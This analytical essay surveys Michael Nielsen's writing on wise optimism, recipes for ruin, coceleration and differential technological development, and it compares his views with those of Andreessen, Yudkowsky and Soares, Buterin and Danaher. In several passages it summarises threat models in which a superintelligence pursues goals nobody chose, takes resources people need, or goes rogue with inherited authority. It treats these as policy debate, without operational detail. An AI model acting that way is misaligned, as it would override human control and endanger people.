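# Michael Nielsen on Wise Optimism about Science and Technology

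## The essay and the danger it starts from

Michael Nielsen (born 1974) is an Australian-American physicist and writer. He helped found quantum computing, the study of computers that exploit quantum mechanics, and wrote its standard textbook with Isaac Chuang. From 2011 to 2015 he worked mostly on artificial intelligence and wrote an online book about neural networks. Greg Brockman, a founder of OpenAI, and Chris Olah, a founder of Anthropic, credit the book with helping to draw them into the field. Nielsen took part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, then stopped working on neural networks and declined any further involvement. He is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a science organization whose motto is "The future, faster." In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) recalls sharing a house in 2018 with Alec Radford while Radford invented GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The work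 excited him, but he kept feeling that its long-run effects might be terrible.

In December 2024, Nielsen published *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024), a long essay that grew out of a personal crisis. He had considered changing careers, becoming an anti-AI activist, and taking his book offline, and he wondered whether he should be working on science and technology at all. A colleague, Catherine Olsson, steered him to ask instead whether someone can be optimistic while believing that technology may give almost anyone the means to end civilization. He calls optimism "wise" if it accepts the danger and then works to overcome it, and "foolish" if it denies the danger.

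The essay falls in the middle of a series of related notes and talks. Nielsen (2023) set out most of the underlying worry in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, which he wrote as an imaginary interview because he thought an ordinary essay would imply more confidence than he had. Shorter notes followed through early 2024, including a set on differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Two talks followed the essay. In the first, *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) used the argument to criticize much of AI alignment research in April 2025, and he added replies to his critics that June. He gave the second, *Which Future?*, at Astera in January 2026 and published it in February.

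### Two pictures of history

Nielsen opens with two rough curves, drawn to guide intuition and not fitted to data. In the one he nicknames Armageddon, a deeper understanding of the world yields more powerful technologies, which let ordinary individuals and small groups do more good and more harm than their grandparents could. So far the harm has stayed below the level that threatens everybody. Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, but he did not endanger humanity. If the curve keeps climbing, it eventually crosses a line past which one deranged person or a small cult could end civilization, and some people would want to. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. It ran several weapons programs in the hope of bringing on an apocalypse, and Nielsen recounts that its attacks killed dozens.

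The other picture, Kumbaya, begins with a decline in violence that the Armageddon curve does not predict. Over the past four centuries, just when science did most to increase individual power, people became less violent toward each other and life became far safer. A common explanation is that cooperation, empathy, shared norms and institutions also grew, fast enough that the harm one person could do in practice hardly changed. Nielsen likens this to the evolutionary step in which competing cells joined into multicellular bodies. He calls the combined protection from a society's markets, laws, norms and technologies its "supply of safety." He chose the phrase because a society can supply too little safety or too much.

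Nielsen treats the Kumbaya record as an achievement that might not last, and that seems right. No private person could destroy civilization in the past four centuries, so that period is little evidence of what would happen if one could. Governments have had that power since the Cold War, and their record is less reassuring. Nielsen counts at least two occasions when one person, Stanislav Petrov in one case and Vasili Arkhipov in the other, stopped a full-scale nuclear exchange.

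Nielsen writes that he would probably leave the whole problem to later generations if artificial superintelligence (ASI) were not on the horizon. By ASI he means a system that can rapidly learn to do nearly all human intellectual tasks far better than an intelligent person, which excludes today's chatbots. ASI puts a kink in the Armageddon curve because it speeds up the discovery of dangerous things along with useful ones, and because anyone who can build one artificial genius can run many copies of it. Defense does not speed up to match, because it often depends on whole societies coordinating through slower-moving institutions.

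Nielsen thinks the question of how much power an ASI gives its user or itself comes before the question of whether it will go rogue and take over, which is the focus of most discussion. Keeping control of an ASI isn't enough for safety, because an obedient one could do enormous damage in the service of a cult like Aum. He puts the argument most concisely in the 2023 notes, where he says that if a hostile ASI could use some capability to seize the world, a person with an obedient ASI could probably use the same capability, or a similar one, to terrible effect.

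### Recipes for ruin

The line on the Armageddon graph corresponds to what Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin, a simple, inexpensive procedure that a small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. In 2023 Nielsen imagined asking an oracle whether there is an easy recipe that would let a bright teenager, with $10,000 and a month's work, build a device that destroys the world. This thought experiment separates two questions. The first is whether such a recipe exists, which depends on physics and present-day technology, not on AI. The second is whether an ASI could find it.

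Nielsen's illustration is ice-nine, from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. It is a form of water that is solid at room temperature and converts any water it touches, so one seed crystal freezes the oceans. A standard rebuttal is that if such a crystal were possible, the jostling molecules of the sea would have formed it long ago. Nielsen accepts that this makes an accident unlikely, but he thinks it is little evidence against deliberate design, because even a moderately complicated arrangement of molecules would almost never arise by chance. He also gives a real example that is partly comparable. About 2.4 billion years ago, some bacteria evolved a new form of photosynthesis, filled the air with oxygen, and very likely poisoned much of the life then on Earth. The poisoning was slow and unplanned, so it doesn't show how someone could cause such a disaster, but it does show that something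 tiny and self-spreading can transform a planet.

Fire is Nielsen's closest everyday prototype of this danger. One person can start a fire for nothing and destroy a great deal, which contradicts the intuition that great destruction must be expensive. In the 2025 postscript, he cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on protection against fire in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to it.

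The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed a similar idea in 2019, the Vulnerable World Hypothesis. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one. Nielsen says Bostrom's hypothesis requires only *some* technology that inevitably ends humanity, perhaps an expensive and difficult one. A recipe for ruin must also be cheap and easy, so claiming that one exists is a stronger claim. Nielsen finds the urn misleading, though he concedes that balls can come in shades of gray, while "recipe" suggests a sharp category. Both terms also make the danger sound like a property of the technology alone. But a pathogen that would devastate one population may do little harm in another that has immunity. The order of invention also matters, since a missile shield that works before many countries have long-range missiles makes a different world from one that arrives afterward.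 By 2026 Nielsen was asking how vulnerable the world is at a given time, with its given institutions, instead of whether the hypothesis is true. He still keeps a category of "dominant" recipes, against which no defense would work, and the only protection from those is never to pursue that branch of research.

Nielsen expects research to lead toward such dangers because deep understanding is inherently dual-use. He takes this idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in a 1955 essay, "Can We Survive Technology?", that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate "the lions from the lambs." Quantum mechanics gave the world semiconductors and much of molecular biology, but it also underpinned nuclear weapons, and nobody could have taken the useful part of the theory without the harmful part. In biology, a scientist who learns how to produce a good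 outcome can often produce the opposite one too, though Nielsen acknowledges that this is a rule of thumb and does not describe even nuclear weapons well. He says that whether deeper understanding yields more good than bad overall is an empirical question about our particular universe.

The 2026 talk adds the case of Castle Bravo, the 1954 test of an American thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 6 its designers expected, because a component they had assumed would stay inert reacted. The excess alone was about 600 times the Hiroshima blast, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. Nielsen concludes that outstanding scientists can miss a deadly possibility latent in nature. The case supports that conclusion, but not the part of his premise about such dangers being cheap and easy to create, since the test required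 the resources of a superpower.

Nielsen's talk included a second example, a section on specific viral agents, which he cut from the published text. He explains that the information was all public knowledge, but he saw no good reason to collect such details and publish them. He knew that critics can call a warning vague for omitting such details, but also irresponsible for including them.

Nielsen does not think this makes ruin inevitable, because he rejects technological determinism, the belief that inventions arrive in a more or less fixed order whatever people choose. He once had sympathy for it. It may hold for simple technologies such as fire and the wheel, which he expects alien civilizations would also find. But as technologies build on one another, the number of possible combinations explodes, and in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he said that nobody will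 ever discover most of them. The institutions that steer research therefore have a lot of influence over which technologies people develop. He points to DDT, ozone-destroying refrigerants and nuclear arms as technologies that societies have partly abandoned or restricted. In the same interview, however, Patel takes parallel discoveries, such as Darwin and Wallace arriving at natural selection almost simultaneously, as a sign that once the building blocks are in place, somebody will put them together. If a recipe for ruin lies one short step beyond knowledge that everyone wants for good reasons, the huge number of other possible technologies offers little protection. Nielsen's own forecast is that recipes for ruin will probably turn up *if* discovery continues under present institutions.

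### Why the evidence is thin

Nielsen does not claim to have proved any of this. He thinks proof faces three obstacles, which he calls persuasion paradoxes.

- The most direct argument for an existential risk, meaning a threat that could plausibly kill every human being, is a detailed and convincing path to extinction. Publishing one would help to create the risk.
- A strong enough argument changes what people do, and so tends to prevent the outcome it predicts. Had someone shown in the early 1940s that nuclear bombs would ignite the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build them.
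- Any path that a human can describe in detail is, by definition, one that took no superhuman intelligence to find.

He means these to hamper both sides. Pointing out that nobody has produced a detailed scenario is a good skeptical argument about, say, meteor strikes, but a much weaker one here.

That is fair, but the paradoxes only explain why evidence might be missing, and a claim that comes with a reason nobody can test it deserves some suspicion. The paradoxes also look less absolute than he makes them, because careful people can sometimes make a concrete and persuasive case, privately or in general terms. Nielsen recalls that Szilard and Einstein went to President Roosevelt with specific claims about which materials would undergo fission and why. In 2024 a group of biologists explained in the journal *Science* why one hypothetical kind of engineered organism could be catastrophic, and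 publicly gave up their own work toward it.

For now, people's views on existential risk seem to depend on their training. Nielsen suspects that physicists and chemists develop, over thousands of hours, a feeling for how much potential is hidden in matter. He thinks many economists find existential risk unconvincing because most of them lack this feeling, just as physicists often have poor intuitions about scarcity. In an email exchange he describes, he and an acquaintance he greatly respects found each other's instincts about recipes for ruin deeply foreign, and neither could prove his own. He compares this to climate science early in the twentieth century, when Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions from different toy models, decades before satisfactory models existed. Nielsen thinks the study of ASI is still at the toy-model stage.

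A recipe for ruin has to be cheap, easy to follow, and able to defeat a society's defenses. Physicists know what matter can do, but these conditions also involve cost and institutions, so an economist's instincts should carry some weight too.

### Would superintelligence speed up discovery?

The premise also depends on ASI greatly accelerating science, which many working scientists doubt. Research requires experiments, equipment, money and time for slow natural processes, as well as thought. Nielsen takes this objection seriously and strengthens it. He says that someone with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power still could not do much medicine, because the human body depends on accidents of evolution that somebody has to observe. Thinking alone achieves the most where an accurate theory already exists. For example, public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange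 secret messages, was implicit in the 1930s theory of computation, and people later discovered it by reasoning. Nielsen replies to the objection that ASI will remove many of today's bottlenecks, partly through robots that gather data on a much larger scale, and that new ones will then appear.

If thinking takes up a share *p* of the time a field needs to advance, and AI makes the thinking *s* times faster, the field speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), a formula known as Amdahl's law. If *p* is 90 percent, even infinitely fast thinking gives a tenfold speedup, which is about what Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, considers plausible for pure mathematics. If *p* is 50 percent, the speedup can't exceed twofold. In *Which Future?* Nielsen speaks of ASI finding unknown threats "ten or a hundred or more times faster." A hundredfold speedup requires everything other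 than thinking to take up less than 1 percent of the time, so his case depends heavily on the robots, or something else, to shorten that work. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), goes further than Nielsen and expects near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology a year or two after AI agents take over invention. The article raises the question of what building such things would physically involve.

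The evidence from 2026 fits rather well with the distinction Nielsen drew in 2023 between problems that theory can solve and problems that need experiments. AI has moved very fast on the theoretical ones. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song settled a decades-old question about the fastest way to compute the network of least total weight linking a set of points, and they credited AI with all the main ideas, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen." Results are more mixed where experiments are needed. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman discusses two systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that did weeks or months of reading, hypothesis-making and data analysis in hours, but he still doubts that science as a whole has sped up. "GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities"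 (OpenAI, November 2026) showed a general-purpose model designing new proteins with some help from specialized models, and lab tests found signs of binding for all five targets. About 11 percent of the designs bound, according to "OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets" (UA.News, November 2026), which is impressive for a general model, but a laboratory also had to make and test the 89 percent that didn't.

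In *How is AI impacting science?*, Nielsen (2023) called AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, the biggest success of AI in science to date. Three years later he told Patel that this success was mainly due to data, since researchers had spent decades and several billion dollars measuring some 180,000 protein structures before anyone could fit the model.

The hundredfold figure therefore looks doubtful for biology or materials, the fields where a physical recipe for ruin would most likely turn up. Nielsen's argument can hold with a much smaller number, because it requires discovery to be faster than defense. If defense develops as slowly as treaties and building codes do, a factor of three or five might be enough.

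Some readers of the 2025 talk took Nielsen's emphasis on power to mean that he thought a rogue ASI would never happen. He denied this, and said only that loss of control is not the fundamental issue. But a rogue system could do great harm without discovering anything. In the talk, Nielsen mentions trading programs that contributed to a 2010 crash, which wiped more than a trillion dollars off markets in 36 minutes, and a Soviet system built to launch missiles automatically if the country's leaders were dead. An ASI that inherited that kind of authority would need no new technology to do harm. It also wouldn't count as a recipe for ruin if it cost a fortune to build. Nielsen concedes this in the postscript, where he relies on the assumption that an expensive ASI will eventually become cheap. The danger from ASI is therefore wider than the premise of his essay, and someone who finds recipes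 for ruin implausible still has reason to worry about loss of control.

In December 2024 Nielsen guessed that ASI was most likely one to three decades away, roughly 2034 to 2054, though he held the guess weakly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in February 2026 that he was 90 percent confident of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, according to Walker in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*. "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports later dates from a panel polled that April and May. Asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. That milestone falls short of ASI as Nielsen defines it, so the panel's forecasts put ASI at the late end of his range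 or beyond it, though the panel answered before the autumn's results in mathematics and computer science. Nielsen's own dates apply "absent strong action or disaster," and he writes that people are collectively deciding the timelines.

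## Speeding up, stopping, or advancing safety and capability together

Someone who accepts that ASI would hasten the discovery of recipes for ruin still has to decide what to do about ASI. The public debate over this has hardened into two camps, which Nielsen calls "accels" and "decels." The accels want to build ASI faster and deny or play down the existential risk. The decels take the risk seriously and see stopping as the only remedy. Nielsen proposes a third position, coceleration, which means advancing safety and capability together as long as safety stays sufficient.

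### The three positions

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, gave accelerationism its best-known statement in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He holds that technology and free markets drive human welfare, and that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology creates. He therefore argues that slowing AI kills people, such as patients whose diseases it would have cured, and he calls such deaths a form of murder. Earlier that year, in "Why AI Will Save the World," he had dismissed fears of an AI takeover, arguing that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, with no evolved drive to survive. He recommended countering misuse by enforcing existing laws and using AI for defense. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, counts him among the "effective accelerationists," or e/acc, a strongly free-market faction.

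An accelerationist can accept that ASI carries risks and still argue that caution has drawbacks too, and that a government strong enough to stop a technology everywhere would itself be dangerous. Nielsen grants both points. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) also suggests that productivity growth may have slowed around 1970 partly because societies built new institutions to manage risk, after leaded gasoline, asbestos and DDT had gone on sale with little oversight. He sees this as a civilization learning to look after itself, but an accelerationist could see the same history as half a century of lost growth.

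Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for stopping in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers grow a modern AI, rather than writing its behavior line by line, by adjusting billions of numbers until its output scores well, and they can't tell from those numbers what goals it will pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to natural selection, which favored ancestors who found calories but produced people who enjoy calorie-free sweeteners. They expect a superintelligence grown this way to have goals nobody chose and, in pursuing them, to take the resources people need to live. Engineers in other fields can learn from their failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody would survive this one. They therefore want an international treaty to monitor advanced AI chips and ban research toward superintelligence, with military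 force against illegal data centers as a last resort.

Nielsen admits that his sketches of the two camps are "simple caricatures," though he thinks they contain much truth. He writes that accels mostly treat safety as easy and leave it to others, and that he has seen some celebrate the decimation of OpenAI's safety team in 2024. That doesn't quite fit Andreessen, who has a theory of where safety comes from. Its weak point is that it requires defense to keep pace with attack, which Nielsen doubts will happen. His sketch of the decels fits Yudkowsky and Soares even less well. He describes some decels as seeing little hope except in slowing or reversing the growth of understanding, but Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop one technology, and Yudkowsky has long favored raising human intelligence. Though pessimistic about engineering, they are fairly hopeful about politics, and they cite the world's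 avoidance of nuclear war as a sign that governments can act in time.

Nielsen's view is close to the reverse. In March 2025 he told the podcaster Sina (2025), in *Michael Nielsen on being a wise optimist about science and technology*, that his instinct was to slow down "very strongly," but that he had little optimism about doing so. He was also kinder to both camps than in the essay. He said that most people involved want good things for the world, that some have thought very hard and still recommend opposite policies, and that this disagreement shows how poor everyone's models of AI are.

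Coceleration requires sufficient safety as capability advances, which is a demanding condition. According to Nielsen, a cocelerationist believes that society already supplies too little safety, especially the kind that no company profits from. If that is true, the condition isn't met today, and a consistent cocelerationist would in practice pause capability work until safety caught up. Unlike the decels, a cocelerationist expects to start again, and expects AI to do a growing share of the safety work. Nielsen gives no measure of "sufficient," so two cocelerationists could disagree about whether anyone should build the next system.

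### Wise and foolish optimism

Nielsen compares accelerationists who deny existential risk to a person who learns they have cancer, decides to "choose optimism," and carries on as though nothing were wrong. He calls them the ideological descendants of the people who promoted asbestos and leaded gasoline as gifts. An accelerationist would answer that, unlike the patient's cancer, existential risk has not yet been established.

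Nielsen also criticizes pessimists. He grew up hearing about the ozone hole, acid rain, overpopulation and nuclear war. At about 14 he read *The Cold and the Dark*, a book on nuclear war by Carl Sagan, Paul Ehrlich and others, and came away thinking that nuclear Armageddon was likely. In his twenties he noticed that many of these predictions had not come true. Treaties had dealt with the ozone hole, and acid rain had faded for reasons he says he only partly understands. He concluded that there is often "a type of hubris in pessimism," because people who don't know of a solution come to believe that none exists.

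Nielsen finds a matching failure of imagination in both camps. Decels say that accels can't show them a concrete path to safety, accels say that decels can't show them a concrete path to doom, and each side finds this unacceptable. He thinks both complaints are reasonable but neither settles anything. That is logically right, but the two possible mistakes have very different consequences. If the decels are wrong, cures and wealth arrive late and people die who could have lived, whereas if the accels are wrong, there may be nobody left to correct the mistake.

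Past survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Nielsen's childhood list included nuclear weapons, climate change and ecosystem collapse, none of which has gone away. Some disasters were prevented partly because people feared them. Governments negotiated the ozone treaties, for example, after scientists raised the alarm. Luck can also be mistaken for safety. If the chance of nuclear war had been a constant half a percent a year, humanity would have had about a two-in-three chance of avoiding one in the 81 years since Hiroshima, but less than a 1 percent chance of avoiding one for a thousand years.

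Nielsen makes a similar point against people who credit nuclear weapons with keeping the peace, saying they are wrong to find 79 years an impressive length of time for a species to survive. Yet he ends the same essay with the physicist Richard Feynman, who came home from the Manhattan Project thinking it was useless to build bridges, and was glad almost forty years later that people had kept building them. If 79 years is unimpressive, Feynman's forty years are weak evidence that his pessimism was wrong.

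Faster change weakens the inference further, as Nielsen recognizes. In his 2026 talk, he limits his considerable faith in human ingenuity to a world "absent ASI," because institutions may adapt too slowly once ASI is finding the threats. The successes he admires came from a slower world, and from problems that left people time to notice and fix errors. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that ASI will leave that time. The argument about hubris still gives a good reason to keep working on safety when no solution is in sight, but not to build ASI before that work has succeeded.

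### Imagination before prediction

Nielsen wants people to get better at imagining futures. Much discussion of AI safety focuses on timelines and probabilities of doom, and Nielsen thinks this turns people into spectators of something they control. He also thinks imagination is more fundamental than prediction, because Alan Turing and I. J. Good had to imagine superhuman machines before anyone could forecast when such machines would arrive.

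His own attempt is "a loving plurality of posthumanities," a future in which ordinary humans live in harmony with many new kinds of minds, including artificial, uploaded and augmented ones. He told Sina that the phrase is a label for a broad range of possible futures. In the essay he regrets that he has little to say about how such beings would organize their societies or what would give their lives meaning. The missing social detail matters for safety because the hard part is making such a future "loving." He points to the long decline in violence and to how single cells came to cooperate in bodies, but neither shows how to get minds of very unequal power to leave each other alone.

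Nielsen coined the word "hyper-entity" to explain how imagined futures affect the present. It means an imagined future object, or class of objects, with no close equivalent today. A city on Mars, a space elevator, world government and ASI are hyper-entities, and lasers, contraceptive pills and international law once were. A dragon isn't one, because nobody thinks of dragons as belonging to the future, but a genetically engineered dragon is. The accelerationist philosopher Nick Land had a related idea, the "hyperstition," a belief that makes itself true. Nielsen is more interested in what the imagined object would do and how it would work.

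Once someone has described a hyper-entity concretely enough, people can organize their work around it. At parties in San Francisco, Nielsen met hundreds of people who had arranged their careers and companies around artificial general intelligence (AGI), even though it did not exist. He calls shared belief AGI's most valuable accelerant. He thinks the same level of belief would dramatically speed up cryonics, and that AGI would arrive considerably later if it became as unpopular as the Vietnam War did. To encourage more good hyper-entities, he suggests a journal or prize for "vision papers," which explore a possibility without offering data or hard results. He also considers an anti-prize for the most damaging invention. It would be named after Thomas Midgley, the chemist who developed leaded gasoline and ozone-destroying refrigerants.

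This is a good account of how AGI gathered momentum, and it implies that public opinion could slow AGI down. But imagination alone doesn't make anyone safer. AGI is Nielsen's best example of a successful hyper-entity, and it is also a step toward the thing he fears. In *The Unimagined Good*, Nielsen (2026) extends the case for imagination to ethics and acknowledges that people have also used it to invent new kinds of evil. He also needs prediction, because the rest of his argument depends on his forecast that ASI will probably hasten the discovery of recipes for ruin.

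### Which technologies are the safe ones?

Nielsen intends "coceleration" as a verb for differential technological development, a policy Bostrom named in 2002. Bostrom defined it as trying to slow the implementation of dangerous technologies and speed up that of beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In his 2019 version, he changed "implementation" to "development", singled out technologies that raise existential risk, and added protection against natural dangers.

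Bostrom favored the policy because he thought a watertight ban on any technology with large commercial potential was probably impossible, and that with self-replicating nanobots a single breach could be fatal. But people could still influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that defenses come first. Nielsen thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be useful, just as locks are worth having on a house even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition seems to have stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology simply by making them expensive to pursue. And because one Dutch company, ASML, has a near monopoly on the machines that print advanced chips, the United States could limit what China buys by putting pressure on a single supplier.

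Deciding which technologies are dangerous is harder. In 2002 Bostrom classed superintelligence as beneficial because it could help the world survive nanotechnology, and he classed surveillance as beneficial too. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on ASI protective, and he wonders how much such judgments depend on which danger people are discussing at the time. Yet he has gradually come to think it plausible that protective technology will need ASI, which he finds unsettling.

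Nielsen works through five more cases. A second-strike capability, the power to retaliate after a nuclear attack, lets one country devastate another, but its purpose is to discourage anyone from attacking. Critics of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" program argued that a missile shield, though it looks purely defensive, would make the protected country more willing to strike first, and that the Soviet Union might do something rash in response. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with ASI, or they might give a company or government control over what people think.

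Nielsen counts vaccines as protective on balance, but an army that has immunized its own side and can deny the vaccine to its enemy could use the disease as a weapon. People also disagree about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which some see as a defense against global warming. In 2019, Bostrom warned against forms that would let individuals drastically change the climate on their own. The climate scientist Alan Robock has warned that geoengineering could disrupt the Indian monsoon and threaten the food supply of a considerable part of humanity.

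Well-informed people often tell Nielsen that such examples aren't ambiguous at all, but they disagree about the answer. Some find brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive, and others find them obviously offensive. Whether a technology is defensive depends on who owns it, who else can get it, and what rivals expect them to do with it, so studying the device alone won't settle the matter. This is a small problem for mature technologies such as flame-retardant building materials, which plainly reduce risk. It is a serious problem for new research, where a policy about the order of invention has the most to offer, because nobody yet knows who will control the result. Nielsen recommends regular reassessment by independent and varied evaluators, perhaps with the help of prediction markets. That would catch some errors, but a funder who changes their mind can't withdraw a discovery that others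 have already read about.

### Defensive acceleration and modest optimism

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, has turned the same idea into something closer to a movement. He set it out in "My techno-optimism," a 10,000-word essay that Fortune (2023) describes as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. He calls his position d/acc, which *Vitalik's new article* (Buterin, 2025) defines as decentralized, democratic and differential defensive acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that make protection easier than attack, and to favor those that don't concentrate power. He argues partly from geography, saying that people on islands and in mountains, which are easy to defend, have tended to live under freer governments than people on the open steppe, and that technology can make the rest of the world easier to defend too.

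Two days after Buterin's essay appeared, Nielsen (2023) praised it in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* for combining ideas that people often think are in tension. He found it a more sensible basis for optimism than either e/acc or doomerism, though he noted that it left open which changes to markets it would require. In the 2024 essay he warned that all such labels, including his own, serve partly as rallying points, and that people who rally to one start to let what they want affect what they believe.

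The d/acc program doesn't address Nielsen's worst case, the dominant recipes for ruin that no defense can stop. Keeping people everywhere away from the research that leads to them would probably take the kind of central authority that Buterin hopes to avoid. His January 2025 update partly addresses this problem. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025), he proposed legal liability for the users, deployers and developers of AI, and a global "soft pause" on industrial computing hardware that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent. Buterin is an accelerationist, but in seeking the ability to impose such a pause he concedes a good deal to the case for stopping.

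In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher asks what optimists about technology are justified in believing. He defines techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. Improvement alone isn't enough, because a miserable world would still be miserable if everyone got one more ice cream a week. Danaher rejects the strong versions of the view because nobody can confidently predict distant technologies, and because inventions need institutions to select the good ones, while markets select what is profitable and democracies select what is popular, neither of which is quite the same as what is good.

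Danaher's argument for a modest optimism has four steps. It is at least possible that technology will help good to prevail, and whether it does depends partly on what people do together. Believing this makes people more likely to act, so they should cultivate the belief and act on it. Danaher supports the link between belief and action with psychological research, including studies in which patients with HIV or breast cancer who believed they could influence their health tended to do better, perhaps because they had less stress and took better care of themselves. Unlike Nielsen's foolish cancer patient, they did something about the disease as well as being hopeful.

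Danaher is cautious in moving from individuals to humanity, and he needs to be. Confidence in ASI attracts money and talent to building it, whereas a patient's confidence doesn't make a tumor grow. His optimism requires only that a good outcome be possible, which most decels could accept if that outcome included a ban on ASI.

Nearly everyone in this debate, including accels, cocelerationists and many decels, assumes that the problems technology causes should be solved with more technology. If a refrigerant damages the ozone layer, someone invents another refrigerant, and if a chatbot misbehaves, someone invents a new way to train it. Nielsen has believed this all his life, but the assumption worries him. He observes that even a technology that helps attack and defense equally moves power toward the people who understand technology, while many others experience it as something done to them.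 He now thinks that the right response may sometimes be to accept what we already have, but he has no principled test for when.

### The posthuman world and the precautionary world

Nielsen ends the essay by reducing humanity's options to two broad futures. In the posthuman world, people build ASI and gradually hand over much of their power to it, including most of the work of keeping everyone safe. In the precautionary world, they slow down radically, limiting ASI, synthetic biology, nuclear weapons and future dangerous technologies while trying to preserve freedom, abundance and creativity.

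Some people would be content for machines to replace us. Nielsen cites a *New York Times* account in which Larry Page, a founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favoring humans over digital life. Nielsen has some sympathy with the wish for new kinds of minds, but he points out that replacing humanity wouldn't remove the danger. Our successors would have their own powerful technologies, probably more than we have, and would have to protect themselves from one another and from whatever came after them.

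Nielsen at first favored the precautionary world. He compares the choice to that of a motorcyclist who sees a chasm ahead and brakes, though he adds that a rider who is already close and going fast enough may do better to try to jump it. By December 2024 he thought both worlds were dangerous, and he had more sympathy for coceleration than 18 months earlier. A precautionary world might stagnate and then come to ruin anyway. He says he hasn't worked out what such a world would look like, which he calls a significant shortcoming of the essay. He has also found surprisingly little serious thought about the institutions and politics of a healthy slowdown, and suggests starting from the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources.

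This makes the comparison lopsided. Nielsen spends pages imagining the posthuman world and only a few sentences on the precautionary one, so a reader can't tell whether slowing down looks unattractive because it is or because hardly anyone has tried to imagine it. By his own account of hyper-entities, people will put little effort into a future that nobody has described. Also, a society that slows down can usually speed up again later, but one that has built ASI may not be able to go back. That favors starting with caution, if slowing down is possible and the controls don't harden into a tyranny that nobody can remove.

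Nielsen still does not commit to either world. He writes that he would choose the posthuman world if he felt confident that the organizations trying to build it put non-market safety first, but he does not feel that confidence. In January 2026, he still had little confidence in the path OpenAI and Anthropic were taking, and he wondered what a healthy approach to ASI would be. He thinks many of the best short-term actions are the same for both worlds, so he planned to work on projects that would help in either, particularly ways to make institutions favor protective technology.

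## What markets make safe, and the dispute over AI alignment

Coceleration depends on enough safety, and companies already supply a good deal of it because it is profitable. A company whose toasters electrocute people loses customers. Nielsen calls this process the safety loop, in which harm, or the expectation of harm, leads a society to correct a technology. The loop works well in markets when the harm comes quickly, has a visible cause, and falls on the customer. His main example is aviation.

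### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers on May 2, 1952. In the 2026 talk, Nielsen said that three Comets broke up in the air within a year, that cracks had spread from the corners of their square windows, and that the industry quickly switched to rounded ones. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case history from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, dates all three break-ups to the second year of service: near Calcutta in May 1953, off Elba in January 1954, and off Naples that April. The break-ups killed 99 people.

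Investigators blamed the first crash on a thunderstorm. After the second, de Havilland modified every part thought to be a possible cause, but nobody suspected metal fatigue in the cabin. Flights resumed on March 23, 1954, and the third aircraft broke up 16 days later. The authorities then withdrew the Comet's certificate, and investigators put a whole fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure to simulate flights. The fuselage failed at the corner of an escape-hatch window after about 3,060 flights, including 1,230 real ones from before the test.

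De Havilland had tested the Comet well beyond what the rules required, and the test fuselage had lasted 16,000 cycles. But engineers had first pumped that fuselage up to twice its working pressure, which changed the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. The Comets that carried passengers had not been treated this way, and they lasted only about 1,000 flights.

On March 16, 2026, Nielsen added a correction to his talk after Soren Bjornstad told him that the square windows weren't the problem and that the myth came from a misreading of the accident report. Bjornstad is right about the passenger windows. The Elba break-up began at an antenna window in the roof, and AeroXplorer's *The De Havilland Comet* notes that the designers knew about stress at corners and had avoided sharp ones. But the shape of the openings did matter. The FAA describes the antenna window as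 squarish too, and attributes the high stress to corners of that shape. Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962), in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, reported further tests on a Comet cabin that focused on cracks at window corners.

The market was only partly responsible for closing the loop. Sales of the Comet never recovered, which gave rival manufacturers a strong reason to avoid the same fate. But it took government engineers and a Court of Inquiry to find the cause. The court published its report on February 1, 1955, according to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*. In 1956, British rules began to require fatigue tests on a cabin that had not already been used for strength tests. Nielsen's essay acknowledges that markets often have "a regulatory assist," but government played a larger role in the Comet case than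 that phrase suggests.

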